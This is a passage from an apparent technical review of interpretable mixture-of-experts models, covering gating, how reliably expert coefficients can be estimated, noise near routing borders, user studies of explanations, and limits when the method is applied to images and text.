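This is enough to fit the original city, which an ordinary additive model cannot fit. Age has two experts, one that adds 2 thousand euros per year and one that subtracts 2 thousand. The gate selects between them according to the side of the river, and the location feature contributes 200 or 400 thousand. More generally, two experts with opposite signs can represent any product of a function of one feature and a function of another. Sums of such products can approximate any continuous interaction between two features, using two experts for each product.

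A penalty $\lambda$ on the differences between the experts for the same feature controls how much the gate matters. With a high penalty, all the experts for a feature become the same curve and the model is an ordinary additive one. Xiong and colleagues measure additivity as the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that its own value explains, averaged over the features. Their results for Californian house prices were as follows:

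| Penalty $\lambda$ | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

The main experiments used a penalty of 0.1. On these data, a penalty of 1 would have made the model noticeably more additive while reducing accuracy by less than 2 per cent. The penalty also prevents overfitting. Without it, going from 4 experts per feature to 16 raised the error from 0.450 to 0.466. With a penalty of 1, the same change lowered the error from 0.458 to 0.446.

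The next table compares the model with others on four of the six datasets. The medical data concern deaths in intensive care, and the song data concern release years. Higher AUC and lower errors are better.

| Model | House prices, error | Intensive care, AUC | Income, AUC | Songs, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.735 | 0.796 | 0.900 | 88.89 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.559 | 0.835 | 0.927 | 85.81 |
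| The same with pairs of features | 0.492 | 0.848 | 0.928 | 83.16 |
| Neural Additive Experts | 0.451 | 0.847 | 0.927 | 78.66 |
| Neural network | 0.501 | 0.835 | 0.914 | 78.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.443 | 0.844 | 0.928 | 78.53 |

The model comes close to XGBoost on every dataset. On the house and song data, it clearly beats a model with one fixed curve per feature, so the gate is useful there. On the income data, the fixed curves do just as well and are easier to explain. On the intensive-care data, the difference between the model and the fixed curves is about as large as the variation between test splits.

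The explanation is a band for each feature instead of a curve. At any value of the feature, the highest and lowest expert curves set limits that the contribution cannot cross, even for inputs unlike the training data. These limits apply to the model, not to the real effect of the feature. For longitudes between −120 and −119 in California, the band is wide because the same longitude includes both coastal and inland areas. Most houses there are near the bottom of the band, and the coastal ones are higher.

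Xiong and colleagues call the explanations exact because the contributions add up to the prediction, but the gate that sets those contributions is hard to read. It works on the outputs of small neural networks, and together with the extra experts it adds about 37,000 parameters to an ordinary neural additive model on the house data and 4.2 million on the song data. The model also blends all four experts for each feature, so changing a house's longitude can alter the contributions of the other seven features. To find the exact effect of a change, the user therefore has to run the model again instead of relying on the plots.

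### Groups that the inputs do not reveal

No gate can separate two groups if the inputs contain no information about which group a case belongs to. Suppose the outcome is $x$ for a random half of the cases and $-x$ for the other half, and $x$ is the only feature. Expectation-maximisation can find both lines because it uses the true outcomes to compute each line's responsibility for each training example. The two formulas are correct and the likelihood is high. But the outcome of a new case is unknown, so the gate can only give each line a weight of one half.

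Hard routing then has to pick one of the lines. Its prediction is exactly right half of the time and off by $2x$ the other half, so its mean squared error is $2x^2$, even though the mixture matches the true structure of the data. Always predicting zero, which is also the weighted average of the two lines, has a mean squared error of only $x^2$.

The result improves if the inputs give some hint of the group. Let $p$ be the probability of the likelier line at a given input. The mean squared errors are

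$$4(1-p)\,x^2 \ \text{ for hard routing}, \qquad 4p(1-p)\,x^2 \ \text{ for the weighted average}.$$

Hard routing has a lower error than always predicting zero only if $p$ is above 0.75. At $p = 0.9$ its error is $0.40x^2$, close to the average's $0.36x^2$, and the extra error may be worth accepting to get a prediction from one readable formula. *Mixture regression for observational data, with application to functional regression models* (2013) proves that, with a large amount of data, weighted averages have a lower expected error when the weights depend on the inputs than when they are fixed, unless the inputs carry no information about the groups or all the formulas give the same prediction.

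More data do not help hard routing here. He and colleagues prove that if a blend of two experts is better in some region than the best single expert for each input, every hard gate over the same experts has extra squared error at least as large as the blend's advantage. In the example, the extra error is $x^2$. Training the experts for hard routing from the start could remove this error by flattening both lines to zero, but a reader would then wrongly conclude that $x$ is unrelated to the outcome.

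An analyst can detect the problem by comparing the responsibilities with the gate's weights. If most training examples clearly belong to one expert once the outcome is known, but the gate's weights for those examples are close to even, the features do not predict the groups well. The problem will also lower accuracy on new data when measured with hard routing.

The model could also report several possible outcomes. Ghosh, Mazumdar and colleagues (2022) suggest this in *On Learning Mixture of Linear Regressions in the Non-Realizable Setting*, because it is unclear how a mixture of regressions without a gate should predict a single value. Their model returns one prediction from each of its $k$ formulas, and they count only the smallest error in the list:

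$$\min_{j \le k}\, \big(y - f_j(x)\big)^2.$$

For the two lines, this error is zero. Such a list can provably generalise to new data, and the bound on the problem's complexity grows at most in proportion to $k$. *Expectation Maximization (EM) Converges for General Agnostic Mixtures* (2026) extends the approach to other kinds of formula, and likewise notes that learning several of them makes sense when the model may return a list.

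Scoring a list only by its best item is lenient. If outcomes lie between 0 and 10, a list of the eleven whole numbers always has an item within 0.5 of the outcome, even though it ignores the inputs. A list is therefore useful only if it is short. Ghosh, Mazumdar and colleagues have in mind product recommendations and text completion, where people are used to choosing from several suggestions, but a bank deciding whether to approve a loan needs one answer.

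A gate can add a probability to each item. If the city's sales data did not record which bank of the river each house is on, a mixture could predict a price of either 220 or 380 thousand euros for a ten-year-old house, with equal probability. No ten-year-old house in the city costs the average, 300 thousand. The analyst could also infer from two such different prices that an important feature is missing from the data, and recording it would improve the predictions more than any change to the model.

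## Do the experts' coefficients reflect real patterns?

The west-bank expert in the invented city adds 2 thousand euros for each year of a house's age. This matches the market because the example defines the market that way. With real data, the coefficient is still exactly the one the model uses, but it may not match the market. Another analyst could fit the same kind of mixture to a new sample of sales and get a coefficient of 0.5 or even −1, and the two models' coefficients could not both be correct for the market.

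On the Rossmann sales data, Ismail and colleagues plot the weights of several linear experts. One expert relies on the number of customers, whether the shop is open and the distance to competitors, while another relies mostly on the range of goods. This difference is not enough to show that the chain has two kinds of shop, because a second training run might produce different experts that predict sales equally well.

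### Different parameters, same predictions

A model's parameters are identifiable if no two settings of them fit unlimited data equally well. Mixtures with a softmax gate have two harmless ambiguities: shifting all the gate's scores equally or renumbering the experts leaves the predictions unchanged. In *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) handle the shift by fixing one expert's gate coefficients at zero, and the renumbering by comparing each fitted expert with the nearest true one. They show that, apart from these two ambiguities, a mixture with normally distributed errors is identifiable under mild conditions, such as that its experts all differ.

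Near-ties between experts' formulas cause more trouble in practice. If two experts had the same formula, moving the border between them would not change any prediction. The two formulas in Ismail and colleagues' small electricity model are close to identical, so the data determine the gate only weakly. The coefficient of 0.82 that explained the choice of expert 1 might be quite different in a model trained on another year's readings.

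Different partitions can also fit the data almost equally well. On Californian house prices, the two versions of REALM by Cheng and colleagues had rather different regions but nearly the same error, so there is little reason to treat either set of 150 regions as the real structure of the housing market. Rudin hopes to find one simple model in a large Rashomon set, but that set may likewise contain many simple models with conflicting coefficients.

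### How a gate can imitate a slope

Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo (2024) studied how fast the coefficients improve with more data in *On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts*. They assume that each outcome is a softmax-weighted average of several experts plus random noise, and that the analyst fits such an average by least squares, possibly with more experts than necessary. With $n$ examples, the error of the predictions shrinks like $\sqrt{\log(n)/n}$, which is close to the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. But the error of linear experts' coefficients can shrink more slowly than any power of $n$, perhaps as slowly as $1/\log n$.

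The cause lies in the product of an expert's formula and its unscaled gate weight. With one feature, this product is

$$F = e^{\beta x}(ax + b),$$

where $\beta$ is the gate coefficient, $a$ the slope and $b$ the intercept. Changing the slope alters $F$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = x\,e^{\beta x}.$$

Changing the intercept alters it at the rate $e^{\beta x}$, and differentiating that by the gate coefficient gives

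$$\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial \beta\,\partial b} = x\,e^{\beta x} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

A joint change in the gate and the intercept can therefore have the same effect as a change in the slope.

For example, when the true relationship is the line $1.1x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, a mixture of the experts $x + 1$ and $x - 1$ can fit it closely, even though both experts have a slope of 1. If $x + 1$ has a weight of $1/(1+e^{-0.2x})$ and $x - 1$ has the remaining weight, their weighted average is $x + \tanh(0.1x)$, which is within 0.0004 of the true line. The extra slope comes from weight shifting slightly toward the higher expert as $x$ rises.

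Larger intercepts can hide a much larger error in the slopes. With the same gate, the experts $-x + 21$ and $-x - 21$ average to within 0.007 of the true line, $1.1x$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it would take over half a million examples to tell the two apart by two standard errors. A reader of the experts' formulas would conclude that the outcome falls as $x$ rises, when it actually rises.

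The proof by Nguyen and colleagues relies on an even simpler ambiguity. It replaces one true expert with two that have the same slope as the original, equal weights, and intercepts $b + c$ and $b - c$, where $b$ is the original intercept. Their average is the original expert for any value of $c$, so no amount of data can determine $c$. This construction needs one more expert than the data require.

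The researchers state the slow rate for linear experts in general, and the error also fell slowly in their simulation with the correct number of experts. As the number of examples $n$ grew from 10,000 to 100,000, the error fell by only 13 per cent, shrinking like $n^{-0.06}$. But the simulated curve drops only from 2 to about 1.54 over the whole range of inputs, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The slow improvement may therefore be due to how little can be learned from such noisy data at these sample sizes, rather than to a permanent limit.

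In the same simulation, the error for experts that pass their linear formula through an S-shaped curve shrank like $n^{-0.54}$, though the two tests used different measures of error. The researchers therefore recommend nonlinear experts. An S-shaped expert is still fairly easy to read because the sign of a coefficient gives the direction of an effect, but the size of the effect now depends on the other features. The slow rate also returns if any true expert of this type gives the same output for every input.

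### What surplus experts cost

Likelihood training would rule out the extreme experts $-x \pm 21$, because it requires each expert to match the outcome on its own. The gate and slope still interact, but this does less damage. In *Demystifying Softmax Gating Function in Gaussian Mixture of Experts*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho (2023) analysed linear experts with normally distributed errors, fitted by maximum likelihood. With the correct number of experts, the errors in all the parameter estimates shrink at the usual rate of about $n^{-1/2}$. With surplus experts, two or more fitted experts can approximate the same true expert, and the errors in their parameter estimates then shrink much more slowly.

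| Error shrinks like | Data needed to cut the error tenfold | Where the rate applies |
|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times as much | all parameters of an expert that one fitted expert matches |
| $n^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times | slopes, when two fitted experts share a true one |
| $n^{-1/8}$ | 100 million times | intercepts and gate coefficients, when two share |
| $n^{-1/12}$ | 1 trillion times | intercepts and gate coefficients, when three share |

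At the rate $n^{-1/8}$, going from a thousand examples to a million reduces the error by a factor of 2.4, compared with 32 at the usual rate. Intercepts are harder to estimate than slopes, partly because two bell curves of noise centred slightly above and slightly below the true value look much like a single, slightly wider curve. The data can therefore hardly distinguish two experts with slightly different intercepts from one expert with more noise.

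Predictions still improve at about the usual rate with surplus experts, so testing accuracy will not reveal that the coefficients are poorly determined. The 2023 paper advises against choosing many more experts than the data need, and suggests merging nearly identical fitted experts and removing those with very small weights.

Bariletto and colleagues reach similar conclusions with Bayesian methods, which give a probability distribution over the parameters instead of a single estimate. If the number of experts is known, the error in the linear experts' estimated parameters shrinks at nearly the usual rate. If the model may include surplus experts, several fitted experts can share one true expert. The error for those experts still shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ for certain nonlinear types, while the researchers cite rates of $n^{-1/8}$ and $n^{-1/12}$ for linear ones.

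They also tested a way of choosing the number of experts, which fits a mixture of each size and picks the one with the highest evidence lower bound, a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. With 500 examples, two features and two true experts, the method chose two in 76 per cent of 100 trials when the borders were blurred and in 84 per cent when they were sharper. With three true experts and four features, it was right in 73 and 78 per cent, respectively. Every mistake was to choose too many experts, which makes the coefficients unreliable.

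All these rates assume that the data come from a softmax mixture, that the inputs and parameters are bounded, and that the algorithm finds the best fit. Real data may have no true experts. If the underlying relationship is curved, for example, a linear expert's slope depends on where its borders fall. The 2024 analysis does not cover such cases, which according to the paper need new mathematical techniques. The exponents are best taken as a warning about surplus experts rather than a forecast of how much data a particular model needs.

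### Using one expert at a time

Hard routing, which uses exactly one expert per input, can avoid this problem. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier result for normally distributed errors, in which hard routing removed the interaction between gate and experts and made the estimates improve faster. The example above shows why. At $x = 0.5$, hard routing would use $-x + 21$ alone and predict 20.5, when the correct value is 0.55. Away from a border, a small change in the gate doesn't affect the prediction, so it can't have the same effect as a change in slope.

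This benefit requires hard routing during training as well. If training used soft routing, the gate has influenced the slopes, so an analyst would first have to refit each expert on the examples in its own region.

Surplus experts are also less harmful with hard routing. If two experts split one true region, both can learn the correct formula, although their standard errors are about 40 per cent larger if each gets half the examples. But the border between them is arbitrary, so the coefficients that explain why an input falls on one side don't reflect a real pattern in the data.

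Changing the gate's formula is less promising for readable models. *Sigmoid Gating is More Sample Efficient than Softmax Gating* (Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo, 2024) gives each expert its own weight between 0 and 1, without requiring the weights to sum to one. With surplus linear experts, this can restore the rate $n^{-1/2}$ if the weight of at least one shared true expert depends on the inputs. But in that case the fitted mixture approaches the best available approximation, not the true function, so the coefficients may converge quickly to the wrong values.

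### Noise near a border

Cheng and colleagues' guarantee for noisy inputs limits the risk that a small error moves an input across a border, even with a correct gate. Let $m$ be the winning expert's lead over its closest rival, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, $B$ an upper limit on the length of each expert's vector of gate coefficients, and $K$ the number of regions. The probability that noise changes the choice of expert is at most

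$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m}{2\sigma B} - \sqrt{2\ln(K-1)}\right)^{2}\right),$$

provided the difference inside the inner brackets is positive. Otherwise the bound guarantees nothing.

If the noise level is 0.1, the limit $B$ is 1 and the lead is 1, then with five regions the difference is $5 - 1.67 = 3.33$ and the bound is 0.4 per cent. With 150 regions, the difference falls to 1.84 and the bound rises to 18.5 per cent.

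This makes large partitions look riskier than they are. The chance that one particular rival overtakes the winner is at most the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $m/(2\sigma B)$. Summing this probability over all $K - 1$ rivals gives another valid bound, which is much lower here.

| Lead | Regions | Cheng and colleagues' bound | Sum over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.0001% |
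| 1.0 | 150 | 18.5% | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 71% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 150 | no guarantee | 93% |

In both columns, halving the lead has a larger effect than having 30 times as many regions. For a real input, an analyst can add random noise a few thousand times and count how often the gate switches, instead of using the bounds.

The theory gives less support for the regions themselves. Cheng and colleagues assume that a true linear gate exists, that the relationship within each region is exactly linear with only a few relevant features, and that each expert trains on examples sorted by their true regions. However, REALM has to discover its regions, and its experts kept most of the features on the tabular data.

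Under these assumptions, they also bound the probability that the chosen expert's nonzero coefficients belong to the wrong features. The bound adds the risks of a wrong gate, of the expert selecting the wrong features in its own region, and of noise causing a switch. They assume that the risk of a wrong gate shrinks as the data grow, but do not estimate it.

If the regions are equally large, the smallest coefficient that the method can reliably detect grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of regions. Going from 5 regions to 150 makes it about 5.5 times as large, so the feature-selection guarantee no longer covers weak effects. The guarantee also requires that irrelevant features are not too closely correlated with the relevant ones, a condition that business and medical data may not meet.

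### An expert that weights the wrong feature

Ismail and colleagues tested their mixtures on artificial data with three features and three groups. The outcome was $x_1$ in one group, $x_2$ in another and $x_3$ in the last. Both the linear and neural gates sent most examples from each group to a separate expert. With the linear gate, the experts' weights were almost ideal, and each expert's largest weight was on the feature that determined its group's outcome.

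With the neural gate, expert 1 received most of the examples whose outcome was $x_1$ but gave the most weight to $x_2$. An explanation based on its formula would describe the computation exactly but be wrong about which feature determined the outcome. The researchers do not give a cause. They reasonably present the case as an example of how readable experts help developers find faults, but they could recognise this fault only because they knew the correct formulas.

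They also generated a time series whose behaviour changes over time. Both mixtures detected the changes, but the one with a linear gate used all three of its experts, while the one with a neural gate used only two. The number of experts in use therefore does not reliably indicate how many distinct patterns a series contains.

### Checking a fitted mixture

The most direct check is to fit the mixture many times. Changing only the random seed tests whether the training algorithm keeps finding the same solution. Resampling the data with replacement, keeping the sample size the same, tests whether the coefficients depend on a few examples. Both tests are necessary, because an algorithm that finds the same solution with every seed can still find a different one for each sample.

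Comparing the runs requires matching their experts, since the numbering is arbitrary. Suppose one run on the city's sales gives expert 1 an age coefficient of 2.1 and expert 2 one of −1.9, while another run gives them −2.0 and 1.9. Averaging by number yields 0.05 and 0, as if age did not matter. After matching, the averages are 2.0 and −1.95. With more experts, an analyst can pair those that handle most of the same inputs. An expert with no clear partner in other runs is a sign that its region is unstable.

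A simpler method, which avoids matching altogether, is to choose one input, find the expert that handles it in each run, and compare those experts' coefficients. If a house gets an age coefficient near 2 in 48 of 50 runs and near −2 in the other two, it probably lies close to a border between experts. The comparison also shows whether the stated reason for a prediction would stay the same if the model were retrained, which a person affected by the prediction is likely to want to know.

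Ordinary standard errors are not a substitute for refitting. If an analyst runs a separate regression in each region, the standard errors will usually be too small because they don't account for uncertainty about where the borders belong.

An analyst can also repeat Ismail and colleagues' artificial test on their own model. The analyst generates new outcomes from the fitted mixture, including realistic noise, then trains a fresh mixture on them and checks whether it recovers the original coefficients, which are known to be correct for the new data. If the method fails even on data from exactly the right kind of model, there is little reason to trust its coefficients on the real data. If it succeeds, the coefficients on the real data could still be wrong, because the real relationship may be curved or an important feature may be missing, and every refit would repeat the same mistake.

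When two experts have nearly the same formula, it is worth merging them and refitting the mixture. If accuracy on new data stays the same, the smaller mixture is easier to read and less affected by the slow rates above.

Sparse experts use only a few features each, so there are fewer coefficients to estimate and compare. But when two features are closely correlated, a penalty on the coefficients may keep one of them in one sample and the other in the next. Refitting the model on different samples and counting how often each feature is kept shows which choices are stable. If two features keep replacing each other, the analyst should report them as a pair, because the analyst cannot tell from the data which one matters.

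## Can people use these explanations?

An exact and stable coefficient can still be useless to a person who has to find it among hundreds of others. Ismail and colleagues built a Rossmann sales model with a linear gate and 20 linear experts. Each expert has a weight for each of 30 features, which makes 600 weights. The gate receives the same 30 features plus the recent errors of the 20 experts, and it needs a weight for each of these 50 inputs for each expert, which adds 1,000. The total of 1,600 is far below the about 70,000 weights of the neural network in the same comparison, but a person who spent ten seconds on each weight would still need almost four and a half hours.

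Reading one prediction is much less work because a single expert makes it. That expert's 30 weights are enough to reproduce the prediction, and reading them takes five minutes. In the printed formula that gives the number of customers a weight of 1.18, no other weight exceeds 0.17 in absolute value, so a reader could grasp most of the formula in seconds.

People can also answer some questions about the whole model fairly easily. To find out whether school holidays matter anywhere in the model, an auditor can read that feature's weight in each expert and each gate score, 40 numbers in total. Predicting the model's output for an unfamiliar shop is harder because the auditor has to compare all the gate scores to know which formula to use.

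### Predicting how a model responds

Ismail and colleagues tested how well 15 people could use explanations of single predictions. The participants saw the data for one shop on one day and two lists of weights. One list contained the coefficients of the expert that made the mixture's prediction, and the other contained SHAP values for a neural network's prediction. For each list, the researchers changed an input and asked them whether that model's output would increase, decrease or stay the same. Across 77 cases, the participants were right 69 per cent of the time with the expert's coefficients and 42 per cent with the SHAP values. They trusted the expert's explanation more in 87 per cent of cases and the SHAP explanation more in 6.5 per cent, and trusted neither in the rest.

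Guessing among three answers would be right about a third of the time, and with only 77 cases, 42 per cent is hard to distinguish from that. The instructions may have caused part of the problem. They told participants that a positive value meant sales rise when the feature rises, and a negative value the opposite. This is true of a coefficient, but a SHAP value can have the opposite sign to the slope. In the printed example, the shop's 712 customers had a SHAP value of −0.82. Anyone who followed the instructions would conclude that more customers reduce sales, but the value might only mean that 712 is fewer customers than in the baseline.

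The result shows that people go wrong when they read SHAP values as slopes, which is an easy mistake to make, but not how well they would do with correct instructions. The two lists also explained different models, so the questions about one model may have been easier than those about the other. Computing SHAP values for the mixture itself would have made the comparison fairer.

Participants were right in only 69 per cent of cases. Within a region, the sign of one coefficient determines the answer, so participants who followed the instructions should have been right almost every time. Some may have misread the list or relied on their own ideas about shops. In other cases, the gate may have switched to another expert.

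The trust result is even harder to interpret. Ismail and colleagues used only cases that both models predicted correctly, so the study could not test whether an explanation helps people notice a bad prediction. Participants also preferred the mixture's explanation, although its typical error on the Rossmann data was almost three times the network's.

### Noticing a bad prediction

Larger experiments have tested whether people notice mistakes, using a single linear formula instead of a mixture. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight features, but with one exception, both versions gave the same rounded price for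 the apartments chosen, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, which is easy to remember. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

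The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so the predicted price was much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with all prices divided by ten had the same result, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the cause.

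Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients was no longer a disadvantage. In a fourth, the researchers told some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without this warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw the coefficients, but with it there was no significant difference.

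Both remedies would be easy to add to a mixture, but the warning would have to check combinations of features as well as each feature's range.

Longer formulas seem to be harder to use. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's output and at estimating prices, although the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards. A Rossmann expert has 30 coefficients. Technical background matters too. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants thought aloud while using explanations to estimate house prices, salaries or energy use. Some found the linear regression explanations reasonable, but less technical participants struggled with the abstract factors.

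The coefficients were very useful to the researchers themselves, who designed the misleading apartments by checking how much the formula added for each bathroom. A developer with time to study a model can find its weak points this way, while someone estimating one price may be better off with a short warning.

### Does seeing the model change decisions?

More recent experiments have also found small effects. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. All of them knew that a model with an average error of 80 bicycles was available. The model was additive, and about half of the participants saw its curves.

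Of the people who had to decide whether to use the model, 64 per cent of those who saw the curves chose it, compared with 60 per cent of those who didn't. Their average errors were 109 and 116 bicycles respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect such a small effect on the errors.

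Control over the prediction mattered more. When participants could change the model's prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 74 per cent chose to use the model, compared with 51 per cent when they had to accept its prediction unchanged. This confirmed an earlier finding by Dietvorst and colleagues. But people who could change the predictions freely had an average error of 100, so most of them would have done better to accept the predictions unchanged.

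People can improve on a model's predictions if the model is bad enough. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately trained an explainable boosting machine on too little data, which gave it odd patterns such as higher bicycle demand in strong winds. In preliminary results from 42 people, their average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. However, when asked which range of a feature's values the model handled badly, they chose correctly only about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

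Everyone in this study saw the model's curves, so the study can't show whether the curves helped. Participants may have relied on what they learned from 16 practice cases with feedback, or on common knowledge, such as that fewer people cycle in strong wind. The model predicted half of the cases badly, which gave participants more room to improve on its predictions than they would have with a normal model.

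Evidence on trust is similarly discouraging. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, an experiment from 2021, found that interpretability did not robustly increase trust, while telling people the actual outcomes had a larger and more reliable effect. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022), a field study at a fashion company, found that employees accepted fewer of an algorithm's recommendations when they could see how it worked. According to an MIT Sloan article, people who can see how a model works may overestimate how well they understand it. The article recommends involving respected colleagues in development and testing, which makes employees more likely to accept the model's recommendations.

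### Familiar concepts and named groups

Mathematically simple models may not be easier for people to predict. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked them to predict which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants did well when the algorithm used a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would, even if a large language model did the ranking. When any of these conditions failed, they did little better than chance, even with algorithms as simple as counting certain words.

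The participants saw only rankings, so the experiment didn't test whether people can use a formula. Still, it suggests that the meaning of a region matters as well as the length of its definition. Most people could predict which houses belong to a region called "west of the river", but they would struggle with a region that depends on a weighted sum of 50 inputs.

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability Through Global Mixture of Experts*, put familiar concepts into the model from the start. Their method is called InterpretCC. In its mixture version, people first sort the features into named groups. For students in online courses, the groups include effort, regularity and proactivity. Each group has its own neural subnetwork, which receives only the features in that group. The gate, also a neural network, gives each group a weight and sets low weights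 to zero. The prediction is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k(x)\, f_k\big(x_{(k)}\big),$$

where $x_{(k)}$ contains the features in group $k$, $f_k$ is that group's subnetwork and $G_k$ is its weight. Suppose the gate gives regularity a weight of 0.7 and effort a weight of 0.3, and their subnetworks predict pass probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8. The model then predicts $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.52$, and a teacher learns that regularity and effort were the groups it combined.

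InterpretCC divides the features among its experts, whereas most interpretable mixtures divide the inputs. In a simpler version without feature groups, the gate selects individual features and passes them to one neural network. On the course data, this gate selected only about 10 per cent of the 45 features for a typical student.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the four courses, the score is the average of the accuracy on students who pass and the accuracy on those who fail, because fewer than 30 per cent pass.

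| Dataset | Ordinary network | Selected features | Named groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course DSP | 82.8 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| Course Geo | 73.0 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| Course HWTS | 73.9 | 82.9 | 78.3 |
| Course VA | 74.9 | 77.8 | 72.1 |
| Breast cancer | 89.7 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
| Artificial data | 86.7 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

InterpretCC roughly matches the ordinary network in accuracy. The figures for named groups are somewhat inflated, though, because Swamy and colleagues tried three ways of grouping the course features (by earlier research papers, by learning patterns and by asking GPT-4) and reported the best one for each course. This gives an average of 79.2 per cent over the four courses, compared with 78.0 for the best single method, grouping by GPT-4, and 76.2 for the ordinary network. The breast-cancer test set has only about 57 cases, so the five-point gain there amounts to three patients.

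InterpretCC shows which features the subnetworks used but doesn't give an exact formula for how they used them. A teacher can see that regularity strongly affected the prediction, but can't work out by hand how one more study session per week would change it.

Even the list of features is incomplete, because the gate receives all the features before it chooses groups. Swamy and colleagues want the model to support statements that it used two aspects of a student's behaviour and no others, but a change in an unlisted feature can alter the weights or bring in another group. They keep the gate a black box, arguing that users want to know which concepts counted and can't act on the reasons for the selection. That may be true for a teacher deciding what to discuss with a student, but not for one asking how the prediction would change if the student behaved differently.

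Swamy and colleagues asked 56 teachers to rate explanations of predictions for four students on a scale from 1 to 5. The version that selects individual features, which has no mixture of experts, scored highest overall, at 3.78. The version with named groups scored 3.41, about the same as a self-explaining neural network (3.38), and an additive network scored 3.20. The teachers found the explanation with named groups the most concise but also the least complete.

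These are opinions about explanations that the researchers had simplified and illustrated for teachers. Nobody tested whether the teachers could predict the model's output or notice its mistakes. The apartment experiments show that people can be worse at noticing a model's mistakes when the model is easy to understand.

### Comparisons still missing for partitioned models

None of these studies compares a hard-routed mixture with a single formula or a black box that makes the same predictions. Researchers could use the design of the apartment experiments to do this, training one mixture and showing some people only its predictions, others the formula of the chosen expert, and a third group both the formula and the gate. Any difference between the groups would come from the explanation.

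The questions would need to include changes that move an input into another region, where the chosen expert's formula no longer applies. Showing the gate should help people answer those questions, unless the extra numbers distract them as the apartment coefficients did. Repeating the test with two experts and with twenty would show how quickly the benefit disappears as the number of experts grows.

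The study should also include some badly wrong predictions, among them a few where the gate picks an unsuitable expert. A person might notice that a formula looks strange for a particular house, a kind of error that people can't find in a model with only one formula. If the effects are as small as those in the bicycle experiment, the study would need more than a thousand participants.

Most study participants so far have been members of the public who used an unfamiliar model for at most about an hour. A loan officer who works with the same five formulas every day might learn them by heart, and would soon notice when the gate selected an odd one. Testing this would take weeks of use in a real workplace.

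## Does the idea carry over to images, text and language models?

A mixture of simple experts suits house prices because every column of the data, such as age or distance from the river, means something to a buyer reading the formula. Photographs and sentences reach a model as long lists of numbers, most of which mean nothing individually. The models that handle such data well also have many layers, whereas the mixtures described so far choose an expert only once.

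### Formulas without readable terms

A handwritten digit in the MNIST collection has 28 by 28 pixels, so a linear expert needs 784 coefficients for each class. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it needs 150,528. Each coefficient is the amount by which the class score changes when one pixel gets brighter by one unit. But people don't recognise a seven by the brightness of single pixels, and if the digit is shifted slightly to the right, every coefficient applies to a different part of the stroke.

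Text has a further problem. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of learned numbers. Let $x$ be an embedding, $w$ an expert's coefficients and $R$ any rotation of the space. Rotating both vectors leaves the prediction unchanged:

$$(Rw)^\top (Rx) = w^\top R^\top R\,x = w^\top x.$$

With two-dimensional embeddings, a suitable rotation changes the coefficients from (3, 4) to (5, 0). The model is the same, although it seems to use both coordinates before the rotation and only one after it. The coefficient on a single coordinate is therefore meaningless unless something else in the model distinguishes that coordinate from other directions.

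Hidden units can do so, because a nonlinear function such as the ReLU acts on each unit separately. Even then, the interesting structure may be spread over many units. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, which such networks do using waves of particular frequencies. They measured how much of each neuron's activity followed a single frequency. The average was 0.34 in ordinary networks and 0.17 in networks with gated linear units, which multiply two linear outputs together and are common in recent language models. Both kinds solved the task almost perfectly, but in the gated networks the waves appeared only in combinations of neurons.

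The usual approach is to have a network turn pixels or tokens into features, which the experts take as input. REALM uses learned features, while Ghosh and colleagues use named concepts. The explanation is then exact only for the step from features to prediction. If "grey legs" adds 2 to the score for a bird, the formula does not show how the network detected grey legs, or whether it relied on the water behind them. Text needs similar preparation for a model such as InterpretCC, because sentences do not come with named groups of features.

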